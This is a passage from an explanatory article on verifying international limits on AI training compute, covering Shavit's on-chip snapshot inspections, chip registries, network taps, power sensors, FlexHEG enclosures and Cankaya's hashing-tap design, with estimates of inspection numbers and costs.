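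840 × aC ÷ (H × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))

The number of inspections needed doubles if an owner has twice as many chips, and halves if the training run inspectors are looking for is twice as large. Shavit's results show how quickly that number grows when inspectors look for small runs.

| Run | FLOP | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
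| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM, a Google model from 2022 | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with a trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

More frequent snapshots reduce the number of inspections needed, but with diminishing returns. In the Chinchilla example, inspectors would need to make about 48,600 inspections a year if chips took a snapshot every 100 days, and 13,300 a year if they took one every ten days. Daily snapshots would reduce this only to 12,600, because nearly every chip in the run already holds a snapshot at the ten-day interval. Daily snapshots could also slow training by about 12%, by the earlier estimate, so Shavit's choice of one every ten days seems sensible.

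Faster detection requires more inspections. To catch the same run within a week of its end, inspectors would need about 25,000 inspections a year, because only about half the chips might hold a snapshot by then. The owner's chips would have to take a snapshot every two or three days to bring the number back to 13,300. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% would double the number of inspections.

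Using fewer chips for longer does little to help an owner avoid detection. With 22 chips, the Chinchilla run would take about 300 days. Each round of inspections would be a tenth as likely to find one of these chips, but there would be ten rounds. Shavit found that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%.

Spreading the run over more chips for less time makes detection more likely. With 2,222 chips, the run would take three days. Only about a quarter of the chips would hold a snapshot, but that is 576 chips instead of 211, and 1,090 inspections would find at least one of them 99.8% of the time.

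Splitting the run between owners is a better way to evade detection. Suppose ten companies each own 100,000 chips and do a tenth of the training. If inspectors examine 1,090 chips at only one company, their chance of finding evidence is about 21%. They would have to examine 1,090 at each of the ten companies to get back to 90%. Shavit proposes treating all the owners in the world as one, which takes many more inspections and may be practical only for the largest runs.

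Developers already train on other companies' chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers. A developer could therefore split a training run among several providers without any of them knowing its full size. Inspectors who found a snapshot on a provider's chip would need the training transcript from the customer, so the rules would have to bind customers as well as chip owners.

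### Why the guarantee starts at twice the limit

Suppose the company from the earlier example owns 100,000 H100s and uses 10,000 of them for its 147-day run. It crosses the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on day 116, so only snapshots from the last 31 days are evidence of a violation.

If inspectors set H at the limit, they would need to examine about six of the company's chips a month under the formula. They would have only about a 45% chance of finding a snapshot from those 31 days in their next round. Since the hashes stay on the chips, another round would raise the overall chance to about 70%.

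Shavit therefore promises 90% detection only for runs of at least 2H. The second half of such a run is at least as large as the limit, and every snapshot from that half is evidence. To be 90% sure of catching runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, a government would have to set the limit at 5 × 10²⁵ and accept twice as many inspections.

Shavit thinks missing a run slightly over the limit may not matter much, because a model's error falls slowly as its developer adds computing power. That is reasonable if the limit is a rough guess at where danger begins. Some other rules avoid this problem. For example, if governments ban certain training data, a snapshot taken soon after the model trained on it can be evidence of a violation, however small the run was at that point.

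### How many inspectors the world would need

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

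Each inspector would have to examine four or five chips per working day, which seems realistic if owners bring them to a central place but less so if inspectors have to travel between data centres. The estimate leaves out the people who would check transcripts, run the trusted clusters and track chip sales. Because the guarantee applies to runs of 2H, 232 inspectors could provide 90% detection only for runs of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Covering runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take another 232 inspectors.

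The stock of chips has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, three times as much as a year earlier. About 16 million H100s' worth was probably running. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the amount added each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If companies added 2.5 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, the total would reach about 53 million H100s' worth by the end of the year.

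These figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares each type of chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of an H100. This unit suits Shavit's formula, in which the number of inspections depends on total computing power, not the number of chips. But the formula assumes that all chips are equally fast. If they aren't, an owner could hide a run on a small number of its fastest chips, so inspectors should choose those more often.

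The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The table applies Shavit's formula to the newer figures, with 90% detection, monthly rounds and a snapshot every ten days. It sets H at half the size of the run so that the guarantee covers the whole run.

| Run that inspectors want to catch | Inspections a year, 20 million H100-equivalents | Inspections a year, 53 million | Inspectors for 53 million |
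|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4 | 6,100 | 16,200 | 16 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,600 | 81,000 | 81 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 306,000 | 810,000 | 810 |

These figures would roughly double if developers trained with 8-bit numbers, since an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as the 16-bit operations Shavit counted. Epoch AI believes that leading companies now widely use 8-bit formats for training.

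A small team could therefore look for runs as large as the biggest one known, but those may not be the runs that matter. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many had used considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covered most of the models Anthropic released that year and that the strongest ones may have used more.

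Anthropic's statement makes it less likely that the most worrying runs will stay near the frontier of size, where a few inspections are enough, as Shavit had hoped. A limit that catches capable models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would require almost three times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021, or more than five times as many with 8-bit training. Governments could afford that many inspectors, but the number needed would keep rising as companies bought more chips and learned to train with less computing.

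Some countries would also have to inspect far more chips than others. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the two countries inspected each other for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, Chinese inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year in the United States, and American inspectors would have to examine about 8,000 in China.

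### What happens at an inspection

In Shavit's design, an inspection has the following steps:

1. The inspector draws a serial number at random and asks the owner for that chip.
2. The owner shows the chip in the data centre or sends it to a neutral site.
3. The inspector checks the serial number, both on the chip itself and electronically.
4. The inspector copies the hashes from the log and compares them with those the owner has reported.
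5. The inspector checks for tampering, especially with the parts that verify the firmware.

Checking the serial number on a label isn't enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors alleged that the men conspired to smuggle servers to China and replace them with dummies bearing the maker's labels and copied serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

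Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the owner's staff in advance, check that the equipment works and look for altered stickers. Even without these checks, the dummies would have failed an inspection of chip logs because they had no logs.

On-site visits work best when many of the selected chips are in one building. Checking all the chips in one server would save time, but those chips have probably worked on the same jobs, so eight of them may provide little more evidence than one. Inspectors should therefore stick to the random list, even if it means more travel.

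To check for smuggling, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US government ask owners to send in specific chips at short notice. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, and a late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. The deadline is short so that the owner can't bring the chip back from another country in time. For log inspections, a short deadline would also leave less time for tampering. But the owner would know which chip the inspectors wanted and could destroy it, so inspectors couldn't just accept an excuse for a missing chip and choose another.

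Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. The 81,000 inspections in the table amount to about 0.15% of 53 million H100-equivalents. But in the Chinchilla example, inspectors examine 13% of the company's chips each year, about 30 times the supercomputing centre's replacement rate. Inspectors looking for small runs would therefore disrupt an owner much more than those looking for large ones.

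### Why sampling needs a complete list

Inspectors can select only chips that are on their list. An owner that kept about 3,200 H100s off the list could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a year.

Market estimates can't reveal a gap of that size. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, while 3,200 H100s are less than 0.01% of 53 million. Inspectors therefore need a registry that lists each chip separately.

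In Shavit's plan, the registry would start at the factory. Monitors would count the silicon wafers and follow them while other companies cut them into chips and package them. If any went missing, whoever held them last would be responsible. The registry would then link each finished chip to its buyer, who would have to report any later sale, loss or damage. Random inspections would check the registry, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip couldn't show it to the inspectors.

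The United States was still far from having such a registry in 2026. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, create one. The bureau's records show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not how many are at a site now. Only foreign data centres in a special approval programme must keep inventories and report on them twice a year. Chips may also pass from Nvidia to the final customer through server makers, distributors and many small resellers, some of them in countries that may not cooperate.

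Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Registering their chips would be a large but manageable task. Smaller owners would be harder to cover, and a company that wanted to hide chips could buy them through a smaller owner.

### Baker's layers of checks

Baker described in detail how inspectors could check a chip registry, mostly with methods from nuclear arms control. The aim is to give inspectors several ways to detect each kind of cheating.

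| How someone might hide chips | How inspectors might find out |
|---|---|
| A factory makes more chips than it reports | Counters on the machines, records of materials bought, checks on everything that leaves |
| A country builds a secret factory | Satellites and spies, suppliers' sales records, visits to suspicious sites |
| An owner removes chips from a declared data centre | Random serial-number checks, cameras |
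| An owner only pretends to destroy old chips | Inspectors at the destruction, or a long storage period first |
| A company runs a secret data centre | Satellite images, purchases of data-centre equipment, visits to suspicious sites |
| A declared data centre holds extra chips | Counting chips, comparing rooms with building plans, watching exits during inspections |

Inspectors would also examine random chips for tampering and interview staff. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering, and judges that some layers alone could catch a violation at least 90% of the time. Baker presents the scheme as evidence that such checks are possible, not as a recommendation.

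The number of layers somewhat overstates the protection, because most of them can fail for the same reason. If a government expels the inspectors, it disables the serial-number checks, the cameras and the building inspections together, though satellites and intelligence agencies would still work. Factory checks would also miss chips that companies bought before the registry began, so governments would first have to find those.

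Baker compared the likely burden of chip inspections with that of IAEA inspections in three ways. The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while the world had 100 to 1,000 large data centres. The agency checked about 25,000 seals a year and perhaps 140,000 other items, while chip inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year, even if the world had 2.5 billion chips. Finally, Baker estimated that interruptions from chip inspections would cost 0.006% of world economic output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. The chip estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that AI chips produce all the world's output and that each inspection stops 100 chips for a day.

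Baker concluded that the costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, where "roughly similar" meant anything less than ten times as large. The calculations assume that a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. In that time, even 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the largest known run. To catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to examine about three times as many chips.

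### Is a month after training early enough?

The IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium is based on how long a country would need to make a weapon from it. Shavit's 30-day period starts when training ends, after the forbidden model has already been made.

Inspectors can sometimes find evidence earlier by setting the alarm below the limit. But large data centres can now complete training runs much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, which Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. At full speed, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 hours.

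Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs a month, each the size of the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

A 40-hour run would be easy to detect afterwards, because more than 100,000 of the 700,000 chips would hold a snapshot. But monthly inspections would almost certainly not detect it until it had finished. More frequent visits would hardly help, since inspectors also need time to check the owner's transcript. Chips that sent their hashes to a server immediately would save only some of that time.

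Whether a month is early enough depends on what the rule is for. If a regulator wants companies to report large runs or test their models before release, it can still, a month later, fine a company or order it to withdraw the model. The delay may also be acceptable to governments that mainly want to know whether a rival is keeping to a shared limit, since one violation might not give the rival a lasting advantage. If the aim is to prevent anyone from having a model that can carry out devastating cyberattacks, a month is too long, because the owner could use the model within days.

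To stop such a run, governments would need to monitor continuously or require permission before training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at the sites where chips are running. If these can't provide enough assurance, owners would have to switch the chips off, which Koopmanschap and Barten also propose as a last resort. On-site monitoring would be far more intrusive than collecting a few chips each month, but inspectors would be there when a forbidden run began.

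In 2026, outside checks on AI developers also rely on people inside the companies rather than on chip logs. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations.

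These embedded assessors could learn about a training run before it starts, which monthly chip inspections can't do. But they work only at companies that invite them, on terms the company has accepted, and can't search for runs at other companies or in other countries. A company could also hide a run from them. Baker and colleagues see a similar weakness in staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Governments could set these up soon because they need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to whoever ordered it.

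## Would recorders outside the chip work better?

Since 2024, several researchers have proposed moving the recorder out of the AI chip and into a separate device, such as a network monitor, a power meter or a sealed box around the chip. A security flaw in an on-chip log can delay the whole processor or require replacing it. A separate recorder can be simple, its designers can concentrate on security, and owners can attach it to chips they already have.

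A recorder outside the chip is also closer to an IAEA instrument. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival governments agree on one open design, keep it as simple as possible and use it on both sides. The owner would scan the devices for hidden parts and take some devices apart. Inspectors would check a random sample for tampering. They would read the records on site with the owner watching, an arrangement that Baker and colleagues explicitly take from the IAEA.

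The main drawback of an external recorder is that it cannot directly record what the chip computes. Inspectors have to work that out from the data going in and out, or from physical signs such as power use.

### Why Baker and colleagues want six layers

The IAEA checks whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues turned these two checks into four questions for AI. Did the owner describe its computing jobs truthfully? Did those jobs follow the rules? Did the owner run any other jobs in its known data centres? Does it have hidden data centres?

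In the study, a "layer" is a set of methods that can answer all four questions. The first layer is the security built into the chips, which includes logs. The second is network taps, and the third is analog sensors. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

An owner can defeat a single layer by getting around any one of its four checks, but with several layers it has to defeat each of them. Attacking the technical layers also takes people who might disclose the attack. One expert told the researchers that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Published credits for leading models list from 287 contributors for GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the work, which would weaken the layers that depend on people.

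The six layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their records, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both.

### Network taps

A network tap copies data as it passes through a cable. In a data centre, it could record pieces of the model that chips exchange and the small programs, called kernels, that the chips run.

A tap records more if it is close to the chip. But the links between chips in one server can carry about a terabyte a second, and chipmakers would have to redesign proprietary parts to fit a tap. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to modify, but a tap there misses whatever the chips inside a server send to each other.

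A tap that kept everything at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore propose keeping only random samples, or analysing the data as they arrive. If the tap kept one byte in a million, the drive would last about 116 days, slightly longer than the card in the IAEA's ALIS camera lasts at one picture a minute.

The samples would contain trade secrets, so trusted computers would examine them and report only the result. These computers would rerun some of the kernels and check whether the traffic fits the jobs the owner declared. In the earlier example, a company trains one model for 147 days but says it trained two, starting the second around day 74. If that were true, traffic from that day would fit a model with random starting weights, and a rerun could show that it doesn't.

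Nobody has yet found a complete way to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared jobs. Encrypted samples are useless unless the owner gives the trusted computers the keys.

### Analog sensors

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would use them to estimate how much computing took place, then check whether the declared jobs account for it. The owner's software can fake a chip's built-in power readings, but it doesn't control a separate meter on the power cable.

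These records are small. One four-byte power reading per second comes to about 126 megabytes a year for each server. The records would stay in the meter until an inspector came to read them.

The difficulty is converting power or running time into FLOP. An AI chip may achieve anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job. One method that Baker and colleagues describe is to count the hours that chips were active and assume that the owner used them efficiently:

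chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 147 days, or 1.47 million chip-days, and the company declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run accounts for 98% of that time if inspectors assume 40% efficiency, but only 79% if they assume 50%. The remaining 21% would be enough for a hidden run of about 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

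Inspectors who assume high efficiency will catch more cheating, but they will also suspect honest companies whose software is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies improve their software. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. But an owner might learn to imitate that pattern with fewer chips and use the rest for something else.

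Sensors can't show whether a job was allowed. Inspectors would still have to rerun parts of the declared training to check the owner's account of it. They would also have to search the building for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

### What the external layers would cost

The most precise results might require a separate tap or sensor for every AI chip, or 20.2 million devices for the frontier AI chips counted earlier. Using one per eight-chip server would reduce that to about 2.5 million. A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but with much larger errors, because they would also measure the power used for cooling and other equipment.

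Storage would add little to the cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text users send to a large model costs about 0.01% as much as running the model on it.

Research is further behind. According to the study, owners will probably be able to get around both the on-chip and the external layers until there is substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the specific problems it lists were receiving little or no work. It identifies $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of external devices, and $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. It recommends building prototypes and having leading experts attack them before starting large-scale production.

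### A sealed processor that could enforce a rule

Those 2024 grants went to Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal by Petrie, Aarne and others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor. It could save weight snapshots much as Shavit proposed, but on hardware built for the purpose.

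If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside, including the one that signs the records. The IAEA's EOSS seal does the same. An optional feature would also blow fuses on the AI chip and destroy it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the processor and the enclosure separate so that different parties can design and make them. A company that secretly weakened one would still have to get past the other. The processor would also have its own protection in case an attacker got through the enclosure, and a reliable clock for rules that depend on time.

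The processor could also enforce rules, such as limits on which other chips an AI chip may communicate with. An owner would then need permission to combine 10,000 chips for a large training run. The processor could stop a 40-hour run before it started, which monthly inspections can't do.

Enforcement could even work in data centres that inspectors don't know about. In one version, the chips slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence, so hidden chips soon become useless. Governments would still have to track chip factories and find older chips that don't require a licence.

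The same lock could be used against the computers' owner, because whoever issues the licences can withhold them to shut the computers down. If the supplier issues them, its government could order it to shut down foreign customers' computers during a trade dispute or a war. Someone who stole the keys for changing the rules might be able to do the same. A fault could also stop lawful work, or destroy an expensive chip if it set off the tamper response.

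One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any enforcement. Baker and colleagues also describe a system in which a few of the owner's chips issue the licences, and inspectors monitor every request but have no veto. The owner would need secure backups, because an attacker who disabled those few chips could stop all the others.

In *flexHEG*, a talk on the proposal, Davidad presented it as a way to protect an owner's secrets and keep its chips available without allowing covert surveillance. He pointed to a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that produced software with no exploitable bugs. But error-free software wouldn't prevent someone with legitimate authority from misusing it, so governments that distrust each other may more readily accept a device that only records.

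Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

### Cankaya's 2026 design

A jointly approved recorder still contains chips, and each side may suspect the other of having altered them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that rival governments should stop trying to agree on a complex chip. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also cites a way to sabotage a chip by changing its chemical make-up but not its layout. Such a change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, so it might escape the scans proposed for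 on-chip security features.

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers and checks what the other's computers send:

1. A tap that the inspector trusts receives a copy of all traffic into and out of a group of AI chips.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes.
3. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of that message. The owner computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
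4. The owner stores the traffic and a list of the jobs it belongs to.
5. The inspector later chooses hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching traffic in a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. Three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party, rerun the job. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

Both sides have to trust the splitter, but it has no electronics. In its simplest form, it is glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

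As in Shavit's design, the inspector holds only hashes and can't recover data that the owner has lost or withheld.

The taps need little capacity if the chips are answering users' questions, because text takes up little space. Cankaya suggests putting a boundary around every few hundred chips. Training involves far more traffic, so the boundary might have to surround the whole cluster. The taps would then record only what entered or left the cluster, not the training itself.

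*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for this outer boundary. It is meant to stop the owner from getting the results of a hidden training run out unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the run itself. The owner might hide the results in the timing of messages or in unused header fields, so the device changes the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers. It can't remove a message hidden in the text itself, so inspectors would have to look for that by rerunning the model and comparing its answers.

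Some information could also escape as radio signals or through the power lines. Cankaya considers keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, sending out the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example would take about 500 years, but a short answer from a forbidden model could still get out in seconds.

The inspector can check the records by sampling. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is. But if 0.1% of the records were false and they covered the same share of the computing, an operator with 100,000 H100s could still hide about 1.27 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 147 days, more than twice the compute used to train Chinchilla.

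Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which is $300 for a $30,000 chip. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Neither figure includes the guards, cameras and inspections that the design depends on.

Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism. One reader of the LessWrong version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, argued in a comment that a cheat could stay within the normal rate of technical errors until inspectors grew so used to false alarms that they ignored anomalies. This seems a serious problem, since a failed check doesn't show whether fraud or a faulty component caused it. The draft calls for tests to find common causes of false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating them, but it doesn't specify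 that procedure.

### Testing the hashing step

Some of the parts already exist. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that automated trading networks, including the German stock exchange's, use fast taps built from FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. It is less clear whether optical splitters would work on the fastest links between AI chips.

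In 2026, the engineering company Amodo Design tested whether ordinary equipment could hash traffic at the speed of a modern data-centre link, in this case 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that a server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were very small. A specialised network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second with its built-in hardware.

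Placing a large server on every link would take up a lot of space, and some schemes would cover more than 10,000 links. Amodo Design concluded that such large schemes would probably need FPGAs or custom chips, which it had not yet tested.

The hashes can also take up a lot of storage. With 1,500-byte packets and a 16-byte hash for each, one busy link would produce about 45 terabytes of hashes a day. A reader of the test report suggested combining the hashes and storing only the result. One 32-byte hash for each second of traffic would take up less than 3 megabytes a day, although the owner would still have to keep the traffic.

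The choice of hash causes another problem. The two fastest methods in the test use a secret key. If only the inspector's device had the key, the owner couldn't forge records. But in Cankaya's design, the owner has to compute the same hashes to check what the tap is sending, so it needs the key too. BLAKE3, which doesn't need a key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. Faster hardware may solve this, but the test doesn't show that the hashing step would work in Cankaya's design.

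### How the recorders compare

| Recorder | What it stores, and where | Protection against tampering | When someone checks | What the data could expose | Use on existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip log | Hashes on the chip or a server; owner keeps the weights | Chip security and visible damage | Monthly random samples in Shavit's examples | Weights and training data, on trusted computers | Only chips that can run secure logging firmware |
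| Network tap with samples | Random pieces of traffic, in the device | Agreed design and tamper-evident case | No set interval; a 1 TB drive lasts 116 days at one byte in a million | Pieces of the model, data and programs | Yes between servers; very hard inside them |
| Analog sensor | Power and other readings, in the device | Tamper-evident case and searches for hidden cables | No set interval; inspectors read it on site | When and how hard the chips worked | Yes |
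| FlexHEG enclosure | Snapshots or other records, depending on the design | Erases its keys if someone breaks in | The processor can check continuously | Everything the chip sends or receives, inside the enclosure | Possible for at least one version |
| Cankaya's hashing tap | Hashes with both sides; owner keeps the traffic | Guards, inspections and checks by both sides | Random checks at any time while records exist | User data and weights, inside a sealed room | Yes |

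### Why keep a log on the chip as well?

An on-chip log can record the weights, data and code directly, so inspectors would be much less likely to mistake one job for another than if they had only a power reading. It could also cover work that never crosses a tapped cable, such as training within one server or inside the boundary around a large cluster.

The two kinds of recorder can also check each other. An owner that stole a chip's secret key could forge a log showing the chip idle, but a power meter would show it running at full speed. If the owner tampered with the meter instead, it would still have to explain the hashes in the log. Using both would follow the IAEA's practice of pairing devices that fail in different ways.

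Chipmakers have already built some of what is needed. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on using existing security features for verification, suggests building on remote attestation and on confidential computing, a related feature that can prove which code is running in a protected area of the chip. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute used this kind of technology to test AI models confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

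External recorders may be most useful in the early years of an agreement, when inspectors are looking for very large violations and many chips have no secure log. As developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, an error of 10% or 20% in a power estimate could hide the training of such a model. By then, owners will have replaced many of today's chips, and precise on-chip logs could be available if chipmakers start designing them soon enough.
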